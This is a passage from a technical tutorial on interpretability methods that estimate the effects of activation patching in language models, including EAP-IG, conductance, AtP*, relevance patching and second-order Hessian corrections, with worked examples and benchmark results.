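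$$\big(u(x') - u(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v\text{'s input}}\; s\Big(\epsilon' + \tfrac{k}{m}(\epsilon - \epsilon')\Big).$$

The first factor is the same as in plain edge attribution patching. The second is the gradient averaged over $m$ blended inputs, and each backward pass still provides gradients for every edge in the model. Hanna and colleagues found $m = 5$ sufficient, so the method takes up to five times as long as the plain version.

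The sum includes the clean prompt but stops one step short of the corrupted one, so this is an endpoint rule. In the tanh example, five steps give −0.776, which misses about a fifth of the effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses ten steps to study steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The blends there are less artificial than a mixture of two sentences, because each point on the path is the same model steered more weakly.

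Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with GPT-2 small. Its circuits were at least as faithful as those from the single gradient on every task, and more faithful on several. Circuits from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. The method also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as a score, because the divergence has zero gradient only at the unpatched input and the method takes gradients at the blends instead.

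*CircuitKIT* also reports a gain for individual neurons, using circuits that keep 70% of a model's neurons. When everything outside the circuit took its value from a second input, the single-gradient circuit kept 89% of the behaviour and the EAP-IG circuit kept all of it. When everything outside was set to zero instead, the EAP-IG circuit kept 24%, while the single-gradient circuit reversed the behaviour, with a logit difference of −0.57 against 1.69 for the intact model. The EAP-IG circuits took a little under twice as long to find.

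EAP-IG needs a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one token by token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out. It also takes gradients at blends of two embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspected that this kind of input caused their worst outliers.

Moving all components at once also means that taking more steps does not bring a component's attribution closer to the effect of patching it alone. In the earlier example $s = z_1z_2$, removing either feature alone from $(1,1)$ changes $s$ by −1. When both move to zero together, the gradient with respect to $z_1$ is $z_2$, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so each feature gets an attribution of −0.5. The two attributions add up to the joint change of −1, but each is half the effect of patching that feature alone.

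One alternative is to blend the clean and corrupted activations at each layer separately, which requires a new set of backward passes for every layer. Mueller and colleagues tested this version too, and its performance ratio was lower than the input version's in nine of eleven combinations of model and task, and higher in only one. The input version is therefore more common.

### Conductance

A hidden unit may change unevenly even when the inputs are blended at a steady rate. Suppose a unit $a$ stays at 0 for the first half of the path, then climbs evenly to 1, and adds $a^2$ to the score. Its contribution rises by 1. The derivative $2a$ is zero over the first half and averages 1 over the second, so its average over the whole path is 0.5, and EAP-IG gives the unit an attribution of 0.5. A second unit $b$ climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over the whole path and adds $0.7b$. EAP-IG gives it 0.7 and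 ranks it above $a$, although patching $a$ would have the larger effect.

Conductance corrects this by weighting each gradient by how far the unit actually moved during that step. With $g_k$ for the gradient at step $k$ of $K$ and $a^k$ for the unit's value there, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

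With small steps, conductance gives 1 for $a$ and 0.7 for $b$. It needs the same forward and backward passes as EAP-IG, plus the unit's activation at every step, which the forward passes already compute.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) turn this into CEAP, a method for scoring edges. They prove that when the score is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the same order as activation patching, whereas integrated gradients can rank them differently. The guarantee doesn't extend to features that multiply. In the example $s = z_1z_2$, both features move evenly, so conductance also gives each −0.5. Wu and colleagues argue that it is still natural to require correct rankings for sums, because the residual stream adds up the outputs of earlier components.

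### Other paths

When several features change, the credit each one gets depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. If we instead raise $x_1$ to its final value and then raise $x_2$, the output changes only during the second step, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Both attributions satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

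Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object that the straight line spends much of its length in flat regions. For one edge in the John-and-Mary task, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so with five steps some of the samples add almost nothing. Their path depends on the model. It starts at the clean activation $\gamma_0$ and repeatedly takes a step of fixed length in the direction that brings the model's output $G$ closest to its output under the corrupted activation $u(x')$:

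$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{q_j}{\lVert q_j\rVert}, \qquad q_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\, \big\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(u(x'))\big\rVert^2.$$

The score is again the total change in activation times the average gradient over the points visited. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three sizes of GPT-2 and report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those found by earlier gradient methods.

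Better circuits do not necessarily mean better estimates, however. In the tanh example, the average slope is 0.482 because it includes the flat part near $a = 2$, and leaving this part out would overstate the effect. The score also multiplies the average gradient by the total change, whereas a true path integral would weight each gradient by the step taken at that point, so completeness no longer holds. The update rule also does not ensure that the path ends at the corrupted activation. Avoiding flat regions may still improve the ranking by keeping important edges from scoring near zero, even if the individual scores are wrong.

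### How stable the scores are

A circuit usually comes from scores averaged over a sample of prompts, and a different sample can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated the variation in the model itself from the variation added by the estimate. They measured the real effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by patching it exactly on each prompt. An edge's real effect typically varied across prompts by about half its mean. Under the single-gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The gradient estimates varied less than the real effects in absolute terms, but their means shrank even more, which made their relative variation larger.

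Next they drew 100 resampled datasets and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, well below the 0.8 they tentatively propose as a minimum for a stable circuit. Changing the settings instead of the data also changed the circuits. On the John-and-Mary task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit from averaging the gradients at the two ends had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 edges, and all of them disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the comparison mainly shows that none of the settings had worked. On subject–verb agreement, where the circuits had 16 to 25 edges, every setting produced a circuit with an overlap of at least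 0.53 with the typical one.

Conductance reduces the part of this instability that comes from the estimate, but no estimator can remove the rest. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits on four models. The circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and their faithfulness was comparable. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, prompts on subject–verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups, so an average over both templates describes neither circuit even if the scores are accurate.

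### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the head reads from each position. When one score is much larger than the others, its weight is close to 1 and barely changes when the scores change slightly. This is another case of saturation, and it can occur in any transformer.

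Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two positions, and the first position's score before the softmax is higher by 6. The first position's weight is 0.9975, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is 0.0025. If patching the first position's key reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The gradient estimate of this change is $-6 \times 0.0025 = -0.015$, which is too small by a factor of more than 30.

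Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching missed in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, were keys and queries of this kind. Their repair uses the fact that the softmax is cheap to compute and comes immediately after the key or query. They recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched key or query, and use the gradient only for what follows:

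$$\text{estimate} = \big(\text{weights}_{\text{patched}} - \text{weights}_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial\, \text{weights}}.$$

For queries, this means combining the second prompt's queries with the clean prompt's keys, which takes about as much computation as ordinary attention. Doing the same for every key separately would be much slower, because each key affects the attention weights at all later positions, but rearranging the calculation reduces the computation to the same level. The correction for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. It accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

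The correction doesn't help if a later operation is saturated, since everything after the attention weights remains linearised. But it does stop keys and queries from appearing unimportant only because their gradients are small. Cheng and colleagues avoided this error by testing the attention weights directly. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for steering a model towards or away from refusing requests, and almost none of the highest-scoring edges led into queries or keys. They then froze all attention weights at their unsteered values and steered again. Performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families, so saturation alone doesn't explain the small scores.

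### Effects that cancel

A component can raise the score directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and lower it indirectly, through a later component that takes the same output as input. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, patching measures a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −9.9 for that path and 0.1 in total, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

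GradDrop, the second of Kramár and colleagues' two changes to attribution patching, interrupts such cancellations. It computes the estimates once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's output, and then averages their absolute values. If a model has $L = 24$ layers and a single layer carries the whole indirect effect in the example, blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by $L-1$ to compensate for the component's own layer, which gives 12.2/23, or 0.53. This is only about half the real effect, but it is five times the plain estimate and probably enough to put the component on the list for exact patching.

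GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or about half that with reuse of intermediate results. Its result isn't an estimate of the patching effect in the usual sense, because it has no sign and depends on how many layers the model has. The evidence that cancellation is the cause is also limited. Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons for which GradDrop helped most clearly. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

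They call the two changes together AtP*. It found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried, although on some prompts the extra backward passes took more computation than they saved. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of it. They therefore recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair. Over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They compared methods by how quickly each found the components with the largest effects, so these results don't measure how close the estimates are to the real values.

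Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for effects that the estimates still miss. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the runs where a given component was patched with those where it wasn't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on how large any missed effect could be. This assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

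### Altered backward passes

Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it, which can make a gradient misestimate the effect of a patch. For example, suppose an activation $z = (3, 4)$ is divided by its length, 5, and the score is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. Patching the activation to $(5, 0)$ leaves its length unchanged and raises the score to 1, a change of 0.4. The gradient at $(3, 4)$ is $(0.128, -0.096)$, which predicts a change of 0.64. This is too large because the gradient extrapolates the decrease in length at the start of the move, but the length returns to 5 by the end.

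If the backward pass treats the length as a constant, the gradient becomes $(0.2, 0)$ and the prediction is exactly 0.4. Nanda recommended this for patches to large components, arguing that clean and patched activations usually have similar lengths but may point in different directions. Freezing the length gives a wrong prediction when a patch changes only the length. Doubling $z$ to $(6, 8)$ leaves the score at 0.6, and the ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change, but the frozen version predicts an increase of 0.6. Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to help most for patches to the residual stream, but did not test this.

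Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods, replaces slopes with ratios. One of its rules for activation functions uses the output divided by the input. In the tanh example this ratio is $0.964/2 = 0.482$, which is the average slope between 0 and 2. The estimate for removing the feature is then exact and needs only one backward pass. However, the rule assumes that the feature is set to zero. If a patch instead lowers it from 2 to 1, the actual change is −0.202, while the ratio gives −0.482 and the ordinary gradient gives −0.071. The ratio overestimates the size of the change and the gradient underestimates it, each by a factor of between two and three.

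Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection, which is that these ratios, unlike gradients, don't in general obey the chain rule. So relevance propagation can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function in different ways, even though their gradients with respect to their inputs are the same.

Relevance patching (RelP) brings this approach to language models. It multiplies the change in activation used in attribution patching by a relevance propagation signal, which preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares RelP with EAP-IG on six tasks and five models, and the two methods largely disagree. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

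EAP-IG circuits were more consistent across examples, but RelP circuits were more specific to their tasks. In a typical EAP-IG circuit for a single example, 88.6% of the components recurred in at least half of the examples, against 78.4% for RelP. Removing a task's own RelP circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For EAP-IG the difference was 0.7 points, so its circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Neither comparison shows which method's scores are closer to the effects of patching.

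GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues (2025), changes the gradient flow through the softmax and through normalisation to account for interactions. Interactions in a softmax can hide the importance of components that serve the same function. Suppose two positions each have an attention score of 5 and contain the information a head needs, and a third has a score of 0 and doesn't. The two useful positions together receive 99.7% of the head's attention. Lowering either score to 0 only reduces this to 99.3%, because the other position takes over the weight, but lowering both reduces it to 67%. The gradient makes each position look dispensable because the output barely depends on either score alone.

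A backward pass that treated the attention scores as less extreme would give both positions substantial credit. This better matches the effect of removing both, but overestimates the effect of patching either one alone, which is almost zero. Gradient estimates are usually tested against single-component patching, so a method scores worse for identifying components that share a function.

### Correcting the estimates with a few exact measurements

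Each of these repairs targets a particular cause of error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead measure the errors directly, whatever their cause. An exact patch shows a component's real effect, and therefore the error in its estimate. If errors follow a pattern, that measured error is also useful for other components. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error on the test prompts. Within one prompt, most errors had the same sign, and each component tended to have a similar error across prompts.

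On a single prompt, GUIDED-AP divides a fixed number of exact patches between two uses. It uses some to measure the errors in a sample that includes components with both large and small estimates, then adds the median error to the estimate for every unpatched component. It uses the rest to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with a method that ran for the same time, used every patch on the largest estimates and left the others unchanged.

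The gain depends on the errors having the same sign and similar sizes. If half the components are overestimated and half underestimated, the median error is near zero, and the patches used to find it would have been more useful elsewhere. Adding the same number to all unchecked estimates also leaves their order unchanged, so the correction improves the size of the estimates more than it helps choose the next component.

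To estimate average effects over many prompts, one can learn a separate correction for each component from a few calibration prompts, using exact patching to measure the true effects. On a factual-recall task, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% without exact patching on the prompts under study. Simply using the average of the exact calibration measurements as the estimate gave errors 6 to 15 times as large. True effects vary more from prompt to prompt than the errors of the gradient estimates do, so a small sample is a better guide to the errors. Calibration takes many patching runs, so it saves computation only after a few thousand prompts.

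Deciding which components to patch requires different information from deciding how to correct their estimates. Suppose a component's estimate is too high by 5 on half the prompts and too low by 5 on the other half. The best constant correction is zero, but an exact patch would remove an error of 5 on every prompt. GUIDED-AP therefore fits separate models for an error's sign and its size. Zhang, Zheng and Wang caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. The next section covers another approach, which computes the leading part of the error from second derivatives.

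### A model on which attribution patching failed

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that the basic estimate can work on one model and fail on another. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two systems that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In both, a vision-language model processes these inputs and a second module generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing "left" with "right", using a synonym or deleting the text. They then patched the second module's residual stream layer by layer, using 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations.

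Attribution patching closely tracked activation patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, where its scores did not reliably show which layers mattered.

Two features of the experiment make a linear estimate difficult. Each patch replaced a whole layer's residual stream, and Nanda had warned that the approximation is bad for such large changes. The score was a squared error between predicted and target movements, which would be curved even if the network were linear. But both features apply equally to GR00T N1.7, so neither explains the difference on its own.

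The models differ in how the instruction reaches the movement module. In GR00T N1.7, attention layers that read from the vision-language model alternate with layers that don't, and only layers at regular intervals can read the words of the instruction. The largest effects were in the early layers that can read them. In π0.5, the module shares its attention with the vision-language model block by block, and the effects were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between architecture and these patterns as a hypothesis, since the models also differ in other ways.

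They used activation patching to check the layers that attribution patching had picked out, so they may have missed important layers in π0.5. Patching every layer of GR00T's 32-layer module takes only 32 extra runs per example, so attribution patching is often unnecessary when studying whole layers.

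## Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Instead of measuring the error of a gradient estimate with exact patches, one can calculate its leading part from the curvature of the score. With the second-order term included, the Taylor expansion is

$$s(z+d) - s(z) = \nabla s(z)\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \text{remainder}.$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score at $z$, with $\partial^2 s/\partial z_p\,\partial z_q$ in row $p$ and column $q$. $d^{\top}Hd$ is the rate at which the slope along $d$ changes as the activation moves in that direction. The remainder after the second-order term $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Hd$ shrinks with the cube of the size of the change, so for small changes this term is nearly all of the first-order error.

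In the tanh example, the second derivative at $a = 2$ is −0.136. Removing the feature means $d = -2$, so the second-order term is $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times (-0.136) = -0.272$. Adding it moves the estimate from −0.141 to −0.414. The actual change is −0.964, so the estimate now captures 43% of the change instead of 15%.

Over a long step, the second-order term can also make the estimate worse. If $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the score rises by 0.233. The first-order estimate is 0.840, and adding the second-order term changes it to −0.439, which is further from the actual change and has the wrong sign. If $a$ goes from 0 to 2, the second derivative at the starting point is zero, so the estimate stays at 2, about twice the actual change.

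In a ReLU network, the second-derivative term is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot correct the estimate of −21 in the tiny readout. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces each ReLU in a trained network with softplus, a smooth approximation, and takes second derivatives without retraining. Most current language models already use smooth activation functions.

### Two backward passes

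The correction needs only the Hessian's product with one vector, $Hd$, and software can compute this Hessian-vector product without forming the matrix:

1. Run backwards from the score to get the gradient $g = \nabla s(z)$, and keep a record of the operations that produced it.
2. Take the dot product $g \cdot d$, treating $d$ as a constant. The result is a single number that depends on $z$.
3. Run backwards from that number. Its derivative with respect to $z_p$ is $\sum_q H_{pq}\, d_q$, which is entry $p$ of $Hd$.
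4. Take the dot product of $d$ with the result and halve it.

For $s = z_1z_2$ at $(1,1)$, removing both features changes them by $d = (-1,-1)$. The gradient of $s$ is $g = (z_2, z_1)$, so $g\cdot d = -z_2 - z_1$, which gives a first-order estimate of $-2$. The gradient of $g\cdot d$ is $(-1,-1)$, and its dot product with $d$ is $2$. The correction is half of this, $1$, and adding it to the first-order estimate gives $-1$, the exact joint effect.

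*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this method to correct attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the correction raised the running time from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt.

### Several smaller steps

A long change can be broken into shorter ones, with a new gradient and a new second-order term at the start of each. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal parts:

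1. Set $h = d/K$ and start a running total at zero.
2. For each $k$ from 0 to $K-1$, set the activation to $z_k = z + kh$ and run the later layers.
3. Compute the gradient $g_k$ at $z_k$ and the Hessian-vector product $H_k h$.
4. Add $g_k\cdot h + \tfrac12\, h^{\top} H_k h$ to the total.

In the tanh example, two sub-steps give −0.879 and five give −0.962. If the Hessian changes at a bounded rate $L$ along the path, the error with $K$ sub-steps is at most $L\lVert d\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling $K$ divides this bound by four. The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because $L$ is unknown. Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ from three points on each path. For a single step, the resulting bound held for 82% of the head–prompt pairs they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

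Ordinary gradients are sometimes a better use of extra backward passes than second derivatives. The multi-step correction with two sub-steps takes four passes, as do four ordinary gradients at midpoints, which give −0.965 (see the table in the previous section). On a smooth curve with short steps, the midpoint rule's error is about one sixteenth of the multi-step correction's for the same number of passes.

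### Results on language models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were completing the John-and-Mary sentences, completing a factual statement, and producing a later year than a given one. To make the second prompt, they swapped the names in the first task and replaced one token with a random token in the other two. The score was the log-probability of the right answer.

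They patched every attention head exactly and picked the five with the largest effects. Their main measure, the top-5 error, is the average absolute error on those five heads as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The results include:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
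| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | – | 30.6 |
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 77.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 75.1 |

A single step reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on the John-and-Mary task, where it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a change in activation that was too large for a second-order expansion. Adding a third-order term did not help there, but taking five shorter steps did.

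In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest effect on the John-and-Mary task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates its effect as 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The single-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the real effect, but this moves the head up to 12th, a difference that would matter in practice. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed overall, and its rank correlation with the exact effects went from 0.568 to 0.567.

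The improvement is much larger for typical heads than for the most important ones. On factual prompts with Pythia-410M, the median relative error over all heads fell from 4.1% to 1.1%, while the top-5 error fell only from 68.7% to 65.6%. The two measures have different denominators, but the difference between a 72% reduction and a 4% reduction is still large. The top-5 error is the more relevant measure when the method is used to find the main components.

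Some of the remaining error on factual prompts probably doesn't come from the expansion. Zhang and Wang integrate gradients separately for each head, which converges to that head's exact effect as the number of points grows. On factual prompts with Pythia-410M, ten points still leave an error of 63.9%, and five second-order sub-steps leave almost the same error. On the John-and-Mary task with the same model, 35 points leave an error of 18.5%, slightly more than ten points. Either the score changes so sharply along the path that both methods miss the change, or the estimates and the exact patches measure slightly different quantities.

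### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the later layers respond to a patch, rather than from the curvature of the patched unit itself. For an attention head this is true by definition, because they patch the head's output and only the later layers come after it. The claim can be tested on neurons, because one can patch a neuron's input, before its activation function.

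Let $u$ be the neuron's input and $f(u)$ its output. The second derivative of the score with respect to $u$ has two parts:

$$\frac{d^2 s}{du^2} = \underbrace{\frac{d^2 s}{df^2}\, f'(u)^2}_{\text{later layers}} + \underbrace{\frac{ds}{df}\, f''(u)}_{\text{activation function}}.$$

Zhang and Wang compared the whole second derivative with $f''(u)$ alone. Across three model families, the whole second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(u)$, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $\tfrac12 f''(u)\,d^2$ gave errors above 750%.

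This comparison leaves out the factor $ds/df$, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Suppose the later layers are linear, and half the neurons raise the score by 3 per unit of output while the other half lower it by 3. The activation function then causes all the curvature, but $f''(u)$ alone would be uncorrelated with it. The low correlation therefore rules out a correction based on $f''(u)$ alone, but it doesn't show that the later layers cause the curvature.

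Another of their results, however, shows a way to reduce the error without second derivatives. Replacing a neuron's input with its value from a second prompt also replaces its output with the value from that prompt, so patching before or after the activation function has exactly the same effect. But when they took the gradient after the activation function instead of before it, the median error of the first-order estimate fell from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B and from 35.2% to 4.3% in Pythia-410M. Most of the error for these neurons therefore comes from linearising the activation function, which attributing to the neuron's output avoids.

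### A reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score divides its size by that of the first-order estimate:

$$R = \frac{|d^{\top} H d|}{2\,|\nabla s\cdot d|}.$$

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable. For the removal in the tanh example, $R = 0.272/0.141 = 1.9$, which correctly indicates an unreliable estimate, although the actual error is 5.8 times the estimate. For the move from 0 to 2, $R$ is zero and gives no warning.

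They tested whether the score could find bad estimates, meaning those with a relative error above 50%, on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the estimates. It caught 89% of the bad ones (recall), and 36% of those it flagged were bad (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, which is the precision one would get by flagging at random.

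They measure overall performance by the probability that a bad estimate gets a higher score than a good one, which was 0.70 for the whole set. It was above 0.97 in every model they tested when they left out either the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation or the quarter with the smallest effects. The score therefore seems to fail mostly on components that matter little. The share of components it flags varies a great deal. In another test on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7%.

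Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. On GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of the computation. But the score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the single-step correction, so applying the correction after computing the score takes no extra computation. The score can save computation only if it is used to choose which components get several sub-steps or an exact patch.

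### Comparison at equal cost

Zhang and Wang compared five sub-steps with ten-point integrated gradients, counting each as ten backward passes per head. The methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and five sub-steps did better on the other two, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. They also report that five sub-steps beat 35-point integrated gradients on Pythia-410M with less than a third of the compute, but the ten-point version did better than both.

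Integrated Hessians addresses a different problem, which is measuring how much feature $j$ affects the attribution to feature $i$. Janizek and colleagues do this by applying integrated gradients to its own output. Their example is a network that outputs a high value when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the same attributions when both are on as when both are off, but Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on. The Hessian at any of the four input combinations would not show this interaction, because the network is flat around each of them.

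Using five sub-steps was more accurate than Integrated Hessians on all nine tasks. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the weight of $\tfrac14$ that Integrated Hessians gives $d^{\top}Hd$, which is half of what a Taylor correction needs. The second-order part alone does give that weight, but when $i = j$ the formula also contains a first-order part, which supplies the other quarter if the score is quadratic. With only one feature, Integrated Hessians equals integrated gradients and is exact. The shortfall therefore appears to come from the version that Zhang and Wang tested.

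GIM had a larger top-5 error than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But Edin and colleagues designed it for another purpose, and their paper, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), evaluates it by the faithfulness of whole circuits. GIM did better on typical components, reducing the median error for Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. The single-step correction reduced it to 1.0%.

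Zhang and Wang also scored edges and tested the resulting circuits on MIB, the circuit-faithfulness benchmark described earlier. In five of six settings, using five sub-steps gave a lower circuit-model distance than either edge attribution patching or its integrated-gradients version. The largest improvement was on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, where the distance was 0.027, compared with 0.070 for integrated gradients. The exception was the John-and-Mary task with Gemma-2-2B, where the distance was 0.054, compared with 0.045 for edge attribution patching.

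### One component or all of them

The compute needed for the correction depends on how many components are corrected. Attribution patching gets all its estimates from one backward pass, but computing the second-order terms exactly generally takes a separate Hessian-vector product for every component. The term for component $i$ alone is $\tfrac12 d_i^{\top} H_{ii}\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the change in that component and $H_{ii}$ is its own block of the Hessian.

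Zhang and Wang avoid this on large models by computing one product for all components together and reading off each component's part. However, that part also contains the interactions with every other component that changes:

$$\tfrac12\, d_i \cdot (Hd)_i = \tfrac12\, d_i^{\top} H_{ii}\, d_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j\neq i} d_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, d_j.$$

In the example $s = z_1z_2$, the first-order estimate for removing either feature alone is already exact. The shared product adds 0.5 to each estimate, giving −0.5, the same wrong value as EAP-IG.

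These interactions can be large. In their work on GUIDED-AP, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of a head's interaction terms with the size of its own term in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio was 5.8 when they included 32 heads and 77 with all 1,152. To separate a head's own term from its interactions, they give each head's change a random sign before computing the product, then multiply that head's part of the result by the same sign. Averaging over many random draws cancels the interactions and leaves the head's own term.

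They used eight such draws on each of 50 calibration prompts to learn which heads tend to have large errors, then patched those heads exactly on new prompts. With 128 patches per prompt and the same projected compute over 10,000 prompts, the error on factual prompts was 31% lower on one model and 35% lower on the other than when they patched the heads with the largest estimates. With only 16 patches per prompt, the learned selection did worse on both models.

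If each component needs its own Hessian-vector product, exact patching is usually the better choice, because a patch takes one forward pass and a single-step correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, since ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching all these heads exactly takes 1,024 forward passes.

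Zhang and colleagues timed the alternatives on Gemma-2-9B, where each of the layers they studied has 14,336 neurons. On the John-and-Mary task, they measured the total absolute error as a share of the total absolute effect:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Single-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five sub-steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
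| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0% | 125 |

The corrections removed most of the error on the 256 neurons they were applied to, and most of the remaining error is in the other neurons. But correcting fewer than 2% of the neurons with five sub-steps took longer than patching every neuron exactly. Part of the difference comes from implementation. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 patches, but Zhang and colleagues ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. Even so, these results support the approach of Kramár and colleagues, who use fast estimates to choose components and then patch those exactly.

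### Sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder can turn one layer's activation into tens of thousands of latents. Patching each one exactly takes a lot of compute, so a correction that needs little would be especially useful. Zhang and Wang tested their correction on autoencoders with 24,576 latents at two layers of GPT-2 small, using the John-and-Mary task. On about 2,500 latents per layer with a measurable effect, it reduced the average absolute error by 82% at one layer and 86% at the other.

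The uncorrected estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, so there was little error to correct. Nobody has reported whether the correction works for latents across many layers of a large model, where changes to early latents pass through much more of the network. Another difficulty arises if an autoencoder's ReLU or similar threshold lies between the patched feature and the score, because the slope changes abruptly when a latent switches on or off. Zhang and Wang leave measuring that effect to future work. They also haven't tested the correction on models with more than 9 billion parameters, and most of their experiments change only one token or name. On prompts that replace a whole landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, one step reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

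## Choosing what to attribute to: concept directions and learned features

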